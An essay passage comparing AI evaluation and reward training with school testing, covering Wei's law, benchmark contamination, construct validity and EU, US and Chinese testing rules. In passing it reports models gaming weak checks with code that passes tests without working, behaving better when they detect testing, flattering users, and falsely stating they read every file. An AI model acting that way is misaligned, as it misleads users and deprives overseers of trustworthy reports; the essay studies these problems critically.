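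A lucky guess that the model presents as certain earns the same score of 1 as a careful solution. The penalty for drifting partly protects the model's other habits, but the developer decides how large that penalty is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that checkable rewards are often less noisy than human ratings, but usually capture "only a narrow notion of quality". A fixed check does remove one source of distortion, the mistaken preferences that a model grader may have and that a model can exploit. A model can still exploit weak checks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without working properly.

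*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) compares AI evaluation with schools that "teach to the test". It argues that the problem is worse in AI because models adapt to an evaluation directly, learning from it while they take it. This describes training on checkable answers well, but not most evaluation, because running a finished model on a benchmark leaves the model unchanged. The score affects later models only if the developer uses it as a reward or to choose between versions. A developer can therefore keep an honesty test out of training, much as an exam board keeps its questions secret until the day of the exam.

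### Wei's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He listed five properties that help:

- everyone agrees what a good answer is;
- a checker needs only seconds to judge an answer;
- it can judge many answers at once;
- its verdict closely tracks the answer's real quality;
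- it can rank answers, as well as pass or fail them.

The list overlaps with the conditions that Tam set for a usable educational outcome. A sudoku has at least the first four properties. Wei gives nutrition as an example of a task that lacks them. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Candid career advice has the same problem.

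Wei predicted that AI would become much better at checkable tasks than at others. His main evidence was that most AI benchmarks have been easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. But he observed that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check, then nearly all the solved ones will be too, even if being easy to check didn't help AI solve them. A better test would compare tasks that are equally hard to do but differ in how easy they are to check.

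Wei's law, even if correct, describes how quickly abilities improve. Honesty could improve more slowly than mathematics without mathematics crowding it out.

Researchers have also found ways to train models on work that no simple program can check. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training in which a grader scores open-ended answers against a rubric. It reports a study where combining rubric scores with checkable answers worked better than either alone. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended examples into multiple-choice questions, so a program can check the model's choice. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for long answers such as mathematical proofs. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning Without Verifiers*, want to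 extend this kind of training to subjects such as law and healthcare.

These methods make what a developer can train less dependent on what a program can check. They can also bring back the problems of rubrics, since a model that learns to pick the better of two apologies may still write a bad one.

Training on checkable answers may also help with other work. *Extending RLVR* cites several studies in which better reasoning improved performance on tasks that don't seem to need much of it. Similarly, in Andhra Pradesh, pupils whose teachers earned bonuses for results in mathematics and Telugu also learned more science.

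### Companies that set their own tests

American schools under No Child Left Behind could not choose which subjects their state tested, whereas AI developers often choose the tests, run them and decide which results to publish. Developers can therefore leave things out more easily, and the gaps in their reporting on energy use and working conditions suggest that some take advantage of this.

A developer's own tests can also mislead it. Gasser and colleagues give the example of the Hubble Space Telescope, which took blurred pictures after its launch in 1990 because its main mirror had the wrong shape. The mirror had passed its tests on the ground, but the instruments were badly calibrated and nobody had made an effective independent check. In AI, test questions can accidentally end up in a model's training data, as OpenAI disclosed about several benchmarks in its technical report on GPT-4.

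A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, as a teacher may during an inspection, so a good result may not reflect how the model usually behaves.

For hard-to-score goals, self-testing has the advantage that a developer can test for a fault before any authority asks. OpenAI could start testing for sycophancy without anyone's permission, whereas Pennsylvania needed years of public hearings to agree on its outcomes.

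### Adding and repeating tests

OpenAI's sycophancy test appeared in a system card less than four months after the failure of the GPT-4o update. Once a test exists, a developer can run it thousands of times. This takes computing and staff time, but displaces much less than a new school exam would, because exams take up lesson time.

Good tests of very capable models take longer to build. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explains that most of the tasks behind its original estimates of AI abilities had taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to develop new ones as models improved. METR's estimate of the length of task that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete half the time ranged from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Writing a thousand more trivia questions is much quicker than designing a week-long task and finding people to do it for comparison. Being able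 to add tests easily therefore helps most with qualities that short questions can reveal.

An evaluator can ask a model the same question twice without the model remembering the first attempt, whereas a pupil who sits the same exam twice remembers it. The evaluator can therefore change one thing at a time. MASK, for example, compares what a model says with and without pressure to lie.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from schools the contrast between being good at exams and understanding a subject well enough to handle new problems. To look for memorised answers, the researchers had one copy of a model pass 100 multiple-choice questions to another copy to answer. In the clean version, the first copy passed on each question as completely as it could. In the noisy versions, one or more copies deleted useful details, reworded the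 question and added irrelevant material.

Several models sometimes scored higher on the damaged questions, which should have been harder to answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the combined fragments led the models to draw on material about the benchmark from their training. That is possible, but several rewordings might also help a model interpret a question that was not in its training data, and 100 questions is a small sample. The experiment is better evidence that similar scores are not always equally trustworthy than that any particular model had memorised the answers.

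### Users and outsiders

A fault that tests don't score can come to light faster in an AI model than in any school system. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and some noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Parents may notice that a school has become unkind, but each family sees only one or two schools.

Users notice some faults much more readily than others. They can easily spot fawning praise for a foolish plan and share a screenshot of it, but they may never learn that a model skipped ten files if its output states that it read them all. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release is still less developed than testing before release.

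Outside evaluators can look for less visible faults and publish what developers leave out, but only if they have access to the model or the company's records.

### Does a model have anything like a teacher's commitment?

The teacher in the multitask model holds some debates without being paid for them, and real teachers and doctors also do work that earns them no bonus.

Gasser and colleagues think AI lacks this protection. They describe people as "less single-minded than machines" and say people often stubbornly ignore even obvious ways to improve a score. But a model doesn't necessarily pursue a high score, and training can give it habits that work against one. In Anthropic's experiments, models learned good conduct from documents about their intended values, and some of it survived later reinforcement learning.

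Whether such habits amount to commitment is disputed. Hardy and Kim warn that a model may reproduce the language of good teaching without tracking what helps pupils learn. A model could likewise talk about honesty without being honest. To study crowding out, researchers need to know whether the habit lasts when training rewards something else, and they can test this without settling whether the model cares.

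A teacher also brings her own commitments to the school and can complain or resign if told to drop everything except test practice, whereas a model's habits come from the developer that sets its rewards. The developer can train those habits away, perhaps without noticing. The closest equivalent to the committed teacher may be the developer's staff, such as the OpenAI testers who felt something was wrong with GPT-4o.

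### Methods borrowed from educational testing

Some researchers look to school assessment for methods rather than warnings. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, apply construct validity to everyday problems in benchmark design. For example, if a benchmark requires answers in a strict computer format, a model that is bad at the format may appear bad at the subject. Schools have the same problem with a child who can do the arithmetic in a word problem but can't read it. Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring the skill that the benchmark isn't meant to test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish results for individual questions, and cites the American professional standards for educational and psychological tests.

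Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, take actual questions from PISA and TIMSS, another international school test. They know how many pupils answered each question correctly, and they use a language model to estimate how many people in the whole world would. If that share is p, the question's difficulty is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is a number that sets the size of each step. With B = 10, a question that one person in a hundred could answer is at level 2. An AI model's results then show how rare its ability would be among people. The scale depends on the language model's guesses about billions of people who never took the tests, although Romero and colleagues checked the method on groups whose results they knew.

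In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) object to treating AI scores on human tests as measures of human qualities. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. A test can compare two groups only if it has measurement invariance, meaning that test-takers with the same amount of a quality have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Researchers can't assume this holds between people and AI models without checking.

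Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5 to show what can go wrong when tests written for people are given to AI. Some statements are scored in reverse, so a 4 for "is talkative" stays a 4, but a 4 for "tends to be quiet" becomes a 2. A model that answers 4 to both averages 3, close to a typical person's score, although it has contradicted itself. A questionnaire on responsibility written for pupils could produce equally meaningless scores for AI. They object to reusing the tests, and want evaluators to build new ones with the same careful methods.

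Koyejo traces the distinction between guiding development and certifying readiness to Michael Scriven, who in 1967 called them "formative" and "summative" evaluation. A developer that misreads a formative score usually wastes some of its own time. A wrong summative score may harm the public, and a regulator, unlike a company, can't try out the system privately first.

### What the law requires developers to test

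Laws now determine some of what AI developers must evaluate, as No Child Left Behind did for American schools. Most of the AI laws focus on catastrophic risks.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with its AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It lists a tendency to invent facts only as a possible source of risk. For each of the four risks, signatories must define "measurable" levels of danger, which resembles the demand for measurable outcomes in outcome-based education. But the code also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so evaluators don't test only for what they thought of in advance.

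The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that early drafts also named violations of fundamental rights. Under the final code, developers should still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but these violations are no longer on the compulsory list. Manipulation stayed on the list even though it is also hard to measure, so difficulty of measurement alone probably doesn't explain the change.

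METR (2026) compares the European code with new American state laws. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for assessing risks that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers write these plans themselves, but the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. From 2028, Illinois will also require yearly independent audits of whether developers followed their procedures, but not of whether their models are safe. Neither these laws nor the code specifically requires developers to test whether their models flatter users or admit ignorance in ordinary conversations.

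China's approach is closer to a school exam. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) is a translation of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions with monthly updates, and sets a pass mark of 90%. It also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Using the same questions for both would be like letting pupils practise on the exam paper. The standard includes separate questions that a model should answer, to discourage models from refusing everything.

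The first group of risks covers content that violates "socialist core values", including harm to the national image. Such content is at least as hard to define as responsibility, but the government wanted it assessed and made it central to the test. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures.

The European and American requirements also create a different incentive from school tests. A school wants a high score in reading, so it drills its pupils. A developer that has to show its model is safe may prefer a low score on a test of whether the model could help make a weapon, so it has a reason to test half-heartedly. The European code therefore requires evaluators to work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as people who might misuse it would. It also requires developers to give outside evaluators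 access to many of their models, and forbids developers from training on the evaluators' tests without permission.
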